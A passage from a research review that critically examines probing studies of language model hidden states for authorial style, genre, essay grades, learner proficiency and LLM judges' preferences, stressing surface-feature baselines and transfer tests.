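In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained models to name which of 27 authors wrote a passage of 20 to 50 words, then tested them on one novel by each author that was kept entirely out of training. Their two largest models, Llama-3-8b and Flan-T5 XL, were about 6.5 times as accurate as guessing on these unseen novels. All the methods did worse on them than on new passages from novels used in training, so part of what they had learned was specific to individual books. Hiding proper nouns had a fairly small effect on accuracy for the unseen novels, so names probably don't explain the rest of what the methods learned.

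Hicke and Mimno also found that Llama-3-8b could name the author of 33 percent of the passages before they trained it for the task, and 88 percent of those by Dickens. It did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages. They take this as a sign that the model had memorized many of the texts. Flan-T5 XL could name the author of only one passage. Sarfati and colleagues doubt that memorization explains their own results, because their models couldn't continue the novels word for word. However, recognizing a passage is easier than reciting it. If a probe for literary merit is trained with classics as the good examples and amateur stories as the bad ones, it can do well by detecting which texts the model has seen many times instead of which are better written.

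In Hicke and Mimno's experiments, shuffling the words reduced Flan-T5 XL's performance so much that it did worse than a baseline that only counts words. They had trained the model on intact sentences and tested it on shuffled ones, whereas Sarfati and colleagues appear to have fitted their probes to the shuffled excerpts. If so, the results are compatible. Vocabulary alone can be enough to identify an author, but a model trained on ordinary prose also comes to depend on word order.

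The evidence for authorial style varies in strength. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared writing by three French authors with imitations by language models and found that text vectors were only moderately to weakly sensitive to the authors' styles.

A quality probe can easily pick up the style signal where it is present. Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe using only the 16 or so directions along which the hidden states varied most could distinguish Eliot from Woolf as well as one using more. Penalizing large weights when fitting a probe makes it rely more on such high-variance directions.

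### Genre

Genre is another possible shortcut, since some kinds of text get higher ratings than others. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether genre can be predicted from Mistral-7B's average hidden state over a passage. The first of its two datasets contains passages that a Mistral model wrote and GPT-4 Turbo sorted into instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code. The second, CORE, contains web pages in categories such as news, opinion and personal blogs.

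The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the generated passages and 0.71 on CORE. F1 combines the share of a category's texts that a probe finds with the share of texts it puts in that category that belong there, and a perfect score is 1. The generated categories are much easier to tell apart. For example, most code could be identified by its brackets and semicolons.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained genre probes on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, and these did worse than the probes on the trained model. They conclude that their probes detect true representations and don't rely on spurious correlations. The control supports only the narrower conclusion that training makes genre easier to predict from the model's activations. A trained model may also encode punctuation and typical vocabulary more clearly than a random one, and a probe could predict genre from those.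 A baseline that predicts genre from such surface features alone would have tested this directly.

### Available features and used features

None of these results shows that a model uses the style information in its hidden states. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) compares models that contain similar style information but differ greatly in how well they recognize authors.

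They studied three copies of ModernBERT, an encoder with 149 million parameters, each trained to match passages by the same group of authors. The passages came from scholarly papers, and the wrong answers came from the same discipline, so topic was of little help. The copies differed in how they compared two passages. One averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each passage and compared the averages. Another compared individual tokens:

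s = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i in one passage, hⱼ is the hidden state of token j in the other, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The formula adds up each token's similarity to its closest match in the other passage. The third copy did the same with groups of two tokens. For comparison, Kulumba and colleagues included E5, an encoder trained for search, not authorship.

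They then trained linear probes to predict surface features from the average hidden state at each layer. In the table, recall is the share of matching passages that a model placed in its top 20 results, and R² is the share of the variation in average word length that the best probe explained.

| Model | Recall in top 20 | R² for word length |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, compares averages | 0.121 | 0.575 |
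| Trained, compares tokens | 0.485 | 0.580 |
| Trained, compares groups of two tokens | 0.497 | 0.579 |
| E5, no authorship training | 0.167 | 0.576 |

Word length can be decoded equally well from all the trained models, even though their recall differs fourfold. So can the frequency of "we" or "the" (R² of about 0.50), full stops (0.47 to 0.50) and colons (0.46 to 0.47). The pattern across layers was also nearly identical. E5 has the same features, so a model doesn't need authorship training to acquire them. Kulumba and colleagues say that ModernBERT already had them before training. This is plausible, but results from E5 can't confirm it because E5 is a different model.

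They attribute the gap to averaging, which discards detail. If an author habitually writes "whilst", that affects one token in a passage of 130, and the average dilutes it. Token-by-token comparison can match that token directly with "whilst" in another passage. Averaging also gives every token the same share of each correction during training, so the model can't learn to favour the revealing ones.

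Kulumba and colleagues also probed averages over tokens, and they tested only for features that a program can count. The better models may therefore hold more information about authors in individual tokens, where these probes would miss it. Even for a feature as simple as word length, the R² was only 0.58. Hidden states thus encode surface features less accurately than a program that counts them directly.

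To find where the models use authorship information, Kulumba and colleagues applied patching to 148 sets of passages. One layer at a time, they replaced the hidden states of a passage by the wrong authors with those of a passage by the right authors. This restored the correct ranking in over three quarters of cases, starting at layer 10 in the averaging model and at layers 15 and 16 in the other two. These layer numbers are less reliable than the probe results. If the swap covers every token, all later layers process the right authors' passage, and the ranking should recover whichever layer is swapped. But recovery was below chance in many early layers, which is hard to reconcile with the method as they describe it.

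For quality, this means that a probe for essay grades may use word length even where the model itself ignores it.

### Why middle layers do well

Probing studies often get their best results from middle layers, as Wang and colleagues did with grammar. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 standard tasks, which involved classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. In nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the last, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialized in predicting the next token.

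Skean and colleagues also measured what they call representation quality, which is about how useful the vectors are, not how good the text is. One measure, prompt entropy, describes how widely the token vectors of a text spread out:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i. If all the tokens point in one direction, S is 0. If they spread equally over four directions, S is log 4, or about 1.39. In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model filtering out detail. In BERT, an encoder, it stays fairly level.

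Another measure, curvature, is the average angle by which the path through the hidden states turns from one token to the next. Three of the study's measures test whether a text's vectors stay similar after small changes, such as randomly swapped characters. In a Pythia model, all the measures were strongly related to performance on the 32 tasks.

A good score on these measures can be a drawback for judging writing. A layer whose vectors hardly change when someone swaps characters is useful for search, because a misspelled query still finds the right page, but it has lost some of the evidence an examiner would use to mark down a careless essay. Entropy does reflect one fault, repetition, which lowers it in the middle layers, but a deliberate refrain would lower it too.

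If a quality probe works best in a middle layer, that is weak evidence that the layer represents quality, because many other properties are also easiest to read there. A probe that used only topic or formality could work best in the same layer.

### Is style in the early layers?

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats a common summary of earlier research, that lower layers capture local grammar and word forms while higher layers support more abstract tasks. This suggests that training quality probes on later layers could keep them from relying on style, but that would work only if style faded with depth.

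Some studies find style in a model's early layers. One is *It's How You Ask* (2026), which gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts in two versions, one with linguistic features associated with men and one with features associated with women. Other studies find it later. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports that the individual numbers inside a model that best distinguish literary styles are in the later layers, though it counted only those in layers 16 to 23.

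| Study | What it measured | Vector for each text | Result by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It's How You Ask* | Gender-associated style | Average over tokens | 96.2% accuracy at layer 1, peak of 98.8% at layer 5 of 28 |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Word length, punctuation, common words | Average over tokens | Similar at every layer |
| Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues | Genre | Average over tokens | Improves with depth |
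| Sarfati and colleagues | Which novel | Last token only | Poor in early layers, best in deep ones |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies summarize a text. If an excerpt ends in "the", the last token's hidden state in an early layer mostly reflects the word "the", because attention has had few chances to bring in information from the rest of the excerpt. An average over tokens includes every word, even in early layers. Style may therefore appear late in Sarfati and colleagues' results because it takes more layers for that information to reach the last token. This can't explain the genre result, which used averages and still improved with depth.

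The layer where style is easiest to detect also depends on the kind of style. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on sentences, complexity was easiest to detect at layer 1, while formality and figurativeness were easiest to detect near the middle of the model. Whether "cold" is a metaphor depends on the words around it, so identifying it takes some processing.

Style does not disappear from the later layers in any of these studies. *It's How You Ask* reports that the difference between its two versions remained strongly encoded throughout the network. In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) found that different layers specialize in different stylistic features, and that combining all the layers made their system better at recognizing authors in unfamiliar kinds of text. A quality probe on a late layer can still draw on style, so choosing a late layer does not remove the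 need for a surface baseline.

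## Probing studies of graded essays and learner texts

A probe trained on grades can draw on style at any layer. It must predict grades better than style alone would, including on texts from a new source, to show that models encode quality. Researchers have tried this with school essays and texts by language learners because both come with thousands of human grades.

### Grades in the hidden states

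In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case that language models encode essay quality. They studied eight models and three collections of essays: *ASAP++*, which adds grades for separate traits to the American *ASAP* essays; CSEE, also in English; and ENEM, in Portuguese. Linear probes could predict the grades from the models' hidden states. This information built up gradually over the layers and remained when the researchers changed how they prompted the model. Probes trained on one essay prompt (the task given to students) also worked to some extent on essays written for another, even though the scoring rubrics differed.

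Nonlinear probes, which can combine numbers in ways that a weighted sum can't, were only slightly and inconsistently better than linear ones. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can already read most of the information about quality. This result describes how the information is encoded, but it doesn't show whether the probe is reading quality or something else, such as essay length, which could be just as easy to read with a weighted sum.

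They also identified "essay scoring neurons". A neuron is one of the numbers that a model computes inside a layer. These neurons correlated strongly with grades and were sensitive to targeted intervention. But *ASAP* grades rise with length, so a neuron that tracked only length would also correlate with grades. For longer essays, more of the essay scoring neurons were in deeper layers, perhaps because a long text takes more stages of processing to summarize.

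Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, found something closer to the opposite. They probed 25 models that had no tuning to follow instructions, using 75 graded responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of English for college students. The test has three writing tasks:

| Task | Average length | Responses | Average R² at the best layer | Models that beat shuffled grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
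| Short answers | 47 words | 21 | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Email giving an opinion | 117 words | 24 | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essay | 214 words | 30 | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

In 23 of the 25 models, the best layer for the short answers was the latest or second-latest among the tasks. Because there were only 21 short answers, the position of that layer is uncertain in most models, but the pattern also held in 8 of the 9 models with a reliable result. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since one compares long and short essays and the other compares different tasks. How length affects the layer where grades are easiest to read remains unclear.

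The last column of the table comes from a control for chance. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 30 grades by luck, so Huang and colleagues randomly reassigned the grades 1,000 times, refitted the probe each time, and checked whether the real grades gave a better result. For the essays, the real grades did better in every model, even after a correction for trying every layer. The control doesn't help with confounds, because shuffling the grades breaks their link with length as well as with quality. A probe that used only length could therefore pass.

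Probes also predicted grades less accurately from layers near the output. The last layer's R² was typically a third lower than the best layer's, and in 14 of the 75 model-task combinations its probe did worse than always guessing the average grade.

### Testing on an unseen essay prompt

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give detailed figures for transfer between essay prompts in *Activations as Features*. They probed individual attention heads, each of which combines information from earlier tokens in its own way, instead of whole hidden states. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so the researchers fitted 1,024 linear probes, each with 128 numbers as input. They gave the model the essay prompt, the essay and an instruction to evaluate it for one trait, such as organization, and recorded each head's output at the last token. They trained the probes on seven of the eight *ASAP*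 essay prompts and tested them on the eighth.

With Qwen3-8B, the best heads reached an average kappa of 0.654 across all traits and 0.709 for the overall grade. The best earlier system built for this task reached 0.597 and 0.679. The far smaller Qwen3-0.6B also beat that system, with 0.622 and 0.689.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with earlier systems is unfair, because they chose the best head by its score on the test essays. Suppose all 1,024 heads had a true kappa of 0.60 and chance gave their measured scores a standard deviation of 0.02. If the heads were independent, the best would score about 0.66. Heads in a real model overlap, so selection probably inflates the score by less than this, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

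Their nonlinear probes did worse than the linear ones, averaging 0.554 against 0.654 for Qwen3-8B. They take this as evidence that the model represents essay traits linearly. But a nonlinear probe can match a linear one, so a lower score mainly shows that it was harder to fit well. For the overall grade, which every essay has, the nonlinear probes scored nearly as high as the linear ones (0.689 against 0.709). The large gaps were in traits such as organization (0.296 against 0.590), for which only half of the essay prompts have grades.

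### How much length could explain

The study has no surface baseline, but *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough one. It grades 1,199 essays from the same eight *ASAP* prompts by length alone, rescaling the lengths for each prompt to fit its grading scale. The table compares this baseline with the probes on Llama-2-7B, which Chi and colleagues also tested with parts of the input missing.

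| Predictor | Kappa with the overall grade |
|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.523 |
| Probe, essay only | 0.579 |
| Probe, essay and essay prompt | 0.583 |
| Probe, essay and instruction | 0.653 |
| Probe, all three | 0.698 |
| One human rater against another | 0.769 |

When the model read only the essay, the best probe scored just 0.056 higher than a baseline that used only essay length. The comparison isn't exact, because the length baseline was tested on a sample of the essays, and rescaling the lengths used information about the test essays that the probe didn't have. But choosing the best head afterwards raised the probe's score, and a baseline that also counted commas or long words might do better than length alone. So most of the essay-only result could come from surface features.

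The full input raised kappa by another 0.119, although the essay's surface features were the same. There are two possible explanations. The model may evaluate the essay when instructed to, and the probe may read the result. The instruction also changes which token the probe reads. Without the instruction, the probe reads the last token of the essay or its prompt, whose vector may mostly serve to predict the next word. Adding the instruction gives the model a few more tokens in which to gather information about the whole essay, which can include its length.

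The results for separate traits don't settle why the essay prompt helped. If it helped because the model could check whether the student had answered it, the grade for keeping to the prompt should improve most, and the grade for conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, should hardly change. But adding the prompt to the essay and instruction raised kappa by 0.050 for keeping to the prompt, 0.222 for organization, and 0.163 for conventions.

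The models' own grades reflect little of the information that the probes detect. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small models to grade the essays directly, and the best method reached a kappa of 0.388, well below that of predictions from essay length alone. The probes do better partly because they are trained on thousands of human grades, which show how raters use the scale, and the models had no such examples.

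### One quality or several

Probes for different traits also provide evidence on whether models hold one quality variable or several. Chi and colleagues calculated a direction for each trait by subtracting the average vector of lower-graded essays from that of higher-graded ones. For five of the eight essay prompts, the directions for different traits were close to parallel, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 (unrelated directions would give 0). For the other three prompts, the average ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85, depending on the model.

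This result could come from correlated grades in the essays rather than a single quality variable in the model. Students who organize an essay well usually spell well too, so largely the same essays get high grades for both traits. The averages for the two traits would then be similar even if the model represented the traits separately.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one trait at a time. They took 26 highly graded responses and had a language model damage each one on a single criterion, such as grammar or cohesion, while keeping its length within 10 percent of the original. Two trained raters looked at all 104 damaged versions and correctly named the damaged criterion every time. The direction for a criterion was then the average hidden state of the intact responses minus that of their damaged copies. After a correction for noise, some of the similarities were:

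| Pair of criteria | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the argument and grammar | −0.10 |
| Cohesion and grammar | 0.39 |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 0.49 |
| Cohesion and vocabulary | 0.61 |
| Grammar and spelling or punctuation | 1.00 |

These results suggest that the model represents several partly separate qualities, at least in the two longer tasks. The last pair appears only in the short answers, where the directions weren't distinct. Each direction rests on 5 to 12 pairs of texts, and the texts may have changed in other ways even if raters recognized the intended damage. Editing hidden states along one direction moved the model's score about as much as editing along another, so the separate directions didn't give separate control.

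The control over length makes length an unlikely explanation for why the directions differ, but it doesn't rule out other surface features. For example, one of the grammar-damaged responses includes "Three tour will be give", which contains unusual word sequences that a model could detect without judging how good the response is.

### Why an unseen prompt is an easy test

American students in grades 7 to 10 wrote the *ASAP* essays under time limits. Li and Ng (2026) point out in *ICLE++* that this makes length a confound. If a probe learns from seven essay prompts that longer essays get higher grades, that will probably hold for the eighth too. The same applies to any other habit that the better students at these schools share, such as using formal transitions. Holding out one prompt therefore tests whether the probe depends on the topic and task, but it leaves the population of writers almost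 unchanged.

The test is oddly hard in another respect. Li and Ng note that two of the prompts ask for persuasive essays, two for stories and four for responses to a source text, each with its own rubric. There is no reason to expect a probe trained mostly on arguments to recognize a good story. Training on a similar task can even make a probe less accurate. Prompts 7 and 8 both ask for stories, yet when Chi and colleagues left prompt 7 out of the training essays, kappa for conventions on prompt 8 rose by 23 percent. The probe seems to have learned something about how raters graded prompt 7 that did not hold for prompt 8.

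A probe may therefore do worse on an unseen prompt because the rubric changed, or do well because the same shortcut still works. A different collection of essays is a better test because it also changes the writers, the raters and the writing conditions. *ICLE++* would suit this purpose. It contains 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English, most of them between 500 and 600 words long, so a probe trained on *ASAP* would gain little by relying on length.

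### Nine collections in seven languages

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, ran a test of this kind with 6,049 texts by language learners. The grades were levels on the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-complete command of a language. The researchers merged the top two levels because C2 was rare. The nine collections, or corpora, assign these levels in different ways:

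| Corpus | Language | Texts | Source of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAEBUC | Arabic | 209 | Average of three raters |
| CEFR-ASAG | English | 299 | Average of three raters |
| ICLE500 | English | 488 | 37 judges compared pairs of texts, and researchers converted the ranking into levels |
| MERLIN (three corpora) | Czech, German, Italian | 2,278 | Standardized language tests |
| COPLE2 | Portuguese | 942 | Language-school tests and accreditation exams |
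| PEAPL2 | Portuguese | 481 | Level of the course the student was taking |
| ELLE | Estonian | 1,352 | Not documented |

The researchers ran the texts through seven embedding models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. This training may make topic more prominent in the vectors than it is in those of a model trained only to predict the next word. The researchers recorded vectors from every fifth layer and fitted five kinds of probe to them. Linear regression assumes that levels lie at equal steps along one direction, while ordinal regression also uses one direction but allows unequal steps. Logistic regression allows each level a separate region. The other two probes were small neural networks, one predicting a number and the other choosing a level.

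The surface baseline used text length, average sentence length and average word length. It combined them with decision trees, so it could also use nonlinear patterns.

In the easier test, the researchers mixed all nine corpora and held out a fifth of the texts. In the harder one, they trained on eight corpora and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each corpus.

| Predictor | Kappa, familiar corpora | Kappa, unseen corpora |
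|---|---|---|
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Average lead of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On unseen corpora, the probes' average fell by about 35 percent (the paper reports 37.9), and most of their lead disappeared. The remaining lead may be smaller than that average implies, because the paper's results for each model and probe average about 0.36 on these corpora, not 0.379. The middle layers were consistently best on familiar corpora, but the best layer and the best kind of probe varied irregularly on unseen ones.

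Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of particular corpora, such as topic, language, task and rating method, rather than a general representation of proficiency. As evidence, they report that the Qwen3-4B probes' predictions on unseen corpora spread increasingly evenly across the proficiency levels, regardless of the true distribution.

Part of this explanation is surely right, because the corpora differ in their typical levels. Most of the English texts in ICLE500 are at B2 or above, while nearly all the Italian texts are at A2 or B1. Based on the paper's level counts, a predictor that recognized only the corpus and gave each text that corpus's average level would reach a kappa of about 0.23 on the nine corpora together. Recognizing only the language would be enough to reach most of that value. This shortcut stops working on an unseen corpus.

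### Other reasons for the drop

The surface baseline's kappa also fell by a quarter, although its three features mean the same thing in every corpus. Some of the drop must therefore come from differences between corpora that would affect any predictor.

Differences in grading are one possible explanation. Kappa measures agreement on the exact level, so a probe can rank texts perfectly and still score badly. In a corpus split evenly between A2 and B1, as the Italian one nearly is, a probe that placed every A2 text at B1 and every B1 text at B2 would separate the two groups perfectly but have a kappa of 0.33. Raters who are one level stricter than those in the training corpora would produce the same shift. The paper reports kappa and F1, which both penalize it. A rank correlation within each unseen corpus would show how well the probe still orders the texts.

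In PEAPL2, the level describes the student's course, not the text. A strong student in a low-level course may write a good text, and a probe's prediction of a higher level for it would count as wrong.

The linear probes had a further problem. The next table gives their results averaged over all tested layers, in order of vector size.

| Model | Numbers in each vector | Kappa, familiar corpora | Kappa, unseen corpora |
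|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-0.3B | 768 | 0.610 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.624 | 0.401 |
| E5-Large | 1,024 | 0.588 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 0.630 | 0.323 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.459 | 0.285 |
| Llama-8B | 4,096 | 0.486 | 0.279 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.531 | 0.248 |

On unseen corpora, the linear probe beat the surface baseline of 0.336 in all three models with short vectors and in none of the four with long ones. A likely reason is overfitting, because a linear probe with 4,096 numbers per text and about 5,000 training texts has almost one weight for every text and can fit accidental patterns. The models differ in other ways, but the result also fell steadily as the vectors grew within the Qwen3 family, where design and training data are the same. Qwen3-4B, which produced the evenly spread predictions, is one of the four models in which the probe did not beat the baseline.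 Chi's probes on Llama-2-7B had only 128 inputs each and a collection of almost 13,000 essays, which may be another reason they held up better.

The average across all the probes understates what the better ones achieved. Averaged over layers, 25 of the 35 combinations of model and probe beat the baseline on unseen corpora. E5-Large, a multilingual version of the E5 encoder, did so with all five kinds of probe, with scores of 0.382 to 0.446.

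The study's highest figure on unseen corpora is 0.520, for the linear probe on the best layer of E5-Large. This is too optimistic, because someone grading a new corpus wouldn't know which model, probe and layer to choose. Judging by the results on familiar corpora, a researcher would have picked the neural-network classifier on Qwen3-8B, which reached 0.740 there. On unseen corpora, that classifier averaged 0.406 over the layers, and its lead of 0.070 over the baseline is a more realistic estimate.

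The results also differed by language. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, one of the neural-network probes did worst on unseen texts in Arabic and Estonian, the only non-Indo-European languages in the study. The researchers suggest that the model may represent proficiency differently in these languages. But the Estonian corpus is also the only one with no documentation of how levels were assigned, so its labels may partly explain the poor results.

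The study gives good reason not to rely on a proficiency probe outside the corpora it was trained on. It doesn't show that the models lack a general representation of proficiency, because a probe can fail to transfer even when the information is there. The probe's remaining lead over the baseline doesn't show that such a representation exists, either. The baseline is weak because it has only three features, and one of them, average word length, is a poor guide to proficiency when the test language is new. Learners at higher levels also use more varied words and make fewer spelling mistakes in any language, so a probe that detected these patterns would beat the baseline on unseen corpora without representing anything more general than style and correctness.

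## Probing studies of preferences between model answers

Two answers to the same question share a topic, language and task. A probe trained on such comparisons can't use shortcuts like differences between source corpora, which probably helped the proficiency probes. It can still use length, formatting and the typical style of the chatbot that wrote each answer.

Several research groups have found that a probe on a judge's hidden states matches known preferences more often than the judge's verdicts do. Mukherjee and Sitaram, who studied 50 judges, call this difference the internal–output gap. The gap may mean that hidden states contain information about quality that the verdict leaves out, but a probe can also beat the verdict for reasons that have little to do with quality.

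### Reading a judgment from inside a judge

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a model two texts, Choice 1 and Choice 2, and ask which is better in some respect. They then write the answer themselves, ending one copy of the prompt with a sentence such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" and a second copy with "Choice 2". They run this contrast pair through the model and record the hidden state of the last token, "1" or "2", after the final layer.

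Suppose Choice 1 is the plain, true reply about Everest and Choice 2 is the formatted, false one. Both hidden states can draw on the question and both replies, so subtracting one from the other should remove what they have in common. One irrelevant difference remains, which is that one prompt always ends in "1" and the other in "2". To remove it, Maiya and colleagues first subtract the average hidden state for each ending:

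dᵢ = (hᵢ,₁ − m₁) − (hᵢ,₂ − m₂)

where hᵢ,₁ and hᵢ,₂ are the two hidden states for comparison i, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages over all comparisons. If the method works, the largest thing left in dᵢ is whether the model's knowledge fits "Choice 1" better than "Choice 2".

The supervised probe learns weights w from human preferences and gives the probability that Choice 1 is better:

p = σ(w·dᵢ)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The unsupervised probe uses no preferences to find its direction. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences dᵢ vary most, and sorts the comparisons by which side of zero they fall on. PCA can't tell which side means "better", so someone has to decide that separately.

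The subtraction doesn't necessarily remove style. Attention may carry information about the first reply to the final "1" and information about the second reply to the final "2". dᵢ would then also contain the difference in formatting between the replies.

### Results on chatbot answers, summaries and stories

Maiya and colleagues tested 15 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. For comparison, they also prompted each model for a verdict and used the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a position.

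On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8 and outperformed prompting. The human judges agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. Maiya and colleagues fitted the probes on a random half of the comparisons and tested them on the other half. Answers from the same chatbots probably appear in both halves, so a supervised probe could score well by detecting which answers come from a chatbot that usually wins.

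The researchers also compared probes with prompting on six other datasets. NEWSROOM and SummEval contain news summaries, and HANNA contains short stories, all rated by people for qualities such as coherence, fluency or surprise. ROCStories, MCTACO and CaTeRS test common sense, for example by asking which of two endings fits a story. On average over these tasks, the unsupervised probe beat prompting in every model except the smallest. A probe on a small model also usually beat prompting a much larger one from the same family. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did even better, and in the Gemma 2 family they beat versions of the model fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

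The most informative results come from training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. The table gives F1 for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Tested on | Supervised, trained on other text ratings | Supervised, trained on ROCStories or MCTACO | Unsupervised, fitted on any other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.63–0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | 0.63–0.66 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | 0.62–0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
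| ROCStories | 0.78–0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO | 0.67–0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS | 0.62–0.75 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.78 |

A probe that had learned to pick sensible story endings or answers ranked news summaries better than a probe trained on other ratings of summaries or stories. It seems unlikely to have learned summary raters' preference for length or tidy formatting from common-sense questions. The unsupervised probes also gave almost the same result whichever dataset they were trained on, and most of their directions were similar, with absolute cosine similarities above 0.7. Maiya and colleagues conclude that these probes find a general feature of belief or judgment.

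If so, the feature may just reflect whether the model agrees with the completed sentence. A model that prefers formatted answers would then agree with "the better answer is Choice 2" in the Everest comparison, and the probe would have the same bias.

The supervised probes trained on text ratings outperformed the unsupervised ones within their own datasets, but most did worse on other datasets. What they learned from the ratings must therefore have been largely specific to each dataset. They may have picked up the raters' habits, stylistic cues that happened to go with high ratings, or accidental patterns in the training examples.

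Maiya and colleagues also tested the probes on *LLMBar*, which includes subsets of comparisons designed to mislead judges. They trained the probes on the ordinary subsets and tested them on the misleading ones. Both the probes and the prompted verdicts did worse on the misleading subsets, but the probes on Llama 3.1 70B declined less than the prompted verdicts on all but one of them.

To check whether the models use the direction they had found, they removed it from the last token's hidden state after every layer and asked for the verdict again:

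x′ = x − ((x·p) / (p·p)) p

where x is the hidden state and p is the probe's direction. The F1 of the verdicts on MT-Bench changed by at most 0.03 in all five models they tested. They suggest that several directions may carry the same information, so removing one has little effect. They also point out that the probe reads the hidden state after the prompt has already named a choice, whereas a verdict comes from the token before. The model may use one feature to assess a choice already in the text and another to make its own.

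### The most prominent feature may not be quality

The unsupervised probe depends on agreement being the most prominent difference between the two prompts in a contrast pair. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) show how this assumption can fail in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They used the same kind of contrast pairs, but to look for what models know rather than for preferences.

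In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". The unsupervised methods identified the reviews' sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent. PCA instead separated the reviews by the added word.

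Both prompts in a contrast pair ended in the same word. If a hidden state were just a sum of separate features, as Maiya and colleagues assume, subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's would have removed that word's contribution. It could also remove a stylistic feature that both prompts share.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A judge's hidden states could similarly encode what a typical rater would prefer, and an unsupervised probe might find that preference instead of which answer is correct.

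Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result about contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two prompts, p⁺ and p⁻, are consistent and confident. For each pair it minimizes

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. If h is 1 when any chosen yes-or-no property holds, such as "Choice 1 is longer", and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. A perfect detector of length therefore scores as well as a perfect detector of truth. PCA doesn't use this formula, but the two methods made similar predictions in the experiments.

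A small invented example shows how a PCA-based probe of preferences could track formatting instead of correctness. Suppose dᵢ has only two numbers. One is +1 or −1, depending on which answer is correct, and the other is +2 or −2, depending on which is formatted. Formatting varies more, so it dominates the direction that PCA finds, and the probe sorts every pair by formatting, regardless of which answer is correct. If the correct answer is also the formatted one in 80 percent of pairs, the probe will still be 80 percent accurate.

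In 2022, a developer of contrast-consistent search suggested that a model may have only a few features that behave like knowledge, so researchers could get around this problem by listing them all and identifying the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree that there would be only a few, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet.

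The transfer results are a better answer for preferences. They suggest that the most prominent feature in those six datasets was broader than the formatting of one dataset, though they don't refute the general argument. Instruction tuning may also help, since Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion emphatically to get an equally clear effect in a tuned model. Maiya and colleagues nevertheless accept that a prompt that makes a model simulate someone else's knowledge can change what a probe finds, and they call this a fundamental limitation.

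Human labels solve the problem only when they separate quality from the distracting feature. A supervised probe worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, where "Banana" had nothing to do with the correct label. If people usually prefer the longer answer, a supervised probe can still learn to use length.

### Scores that the verdict rounds off

A judge model may also represent an answer's quality more precisely than its rating can show. Girrbach, Su and colleagues studied judges that rate one answer at a time, on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025). They had 12 judges rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts and sampled each rating ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

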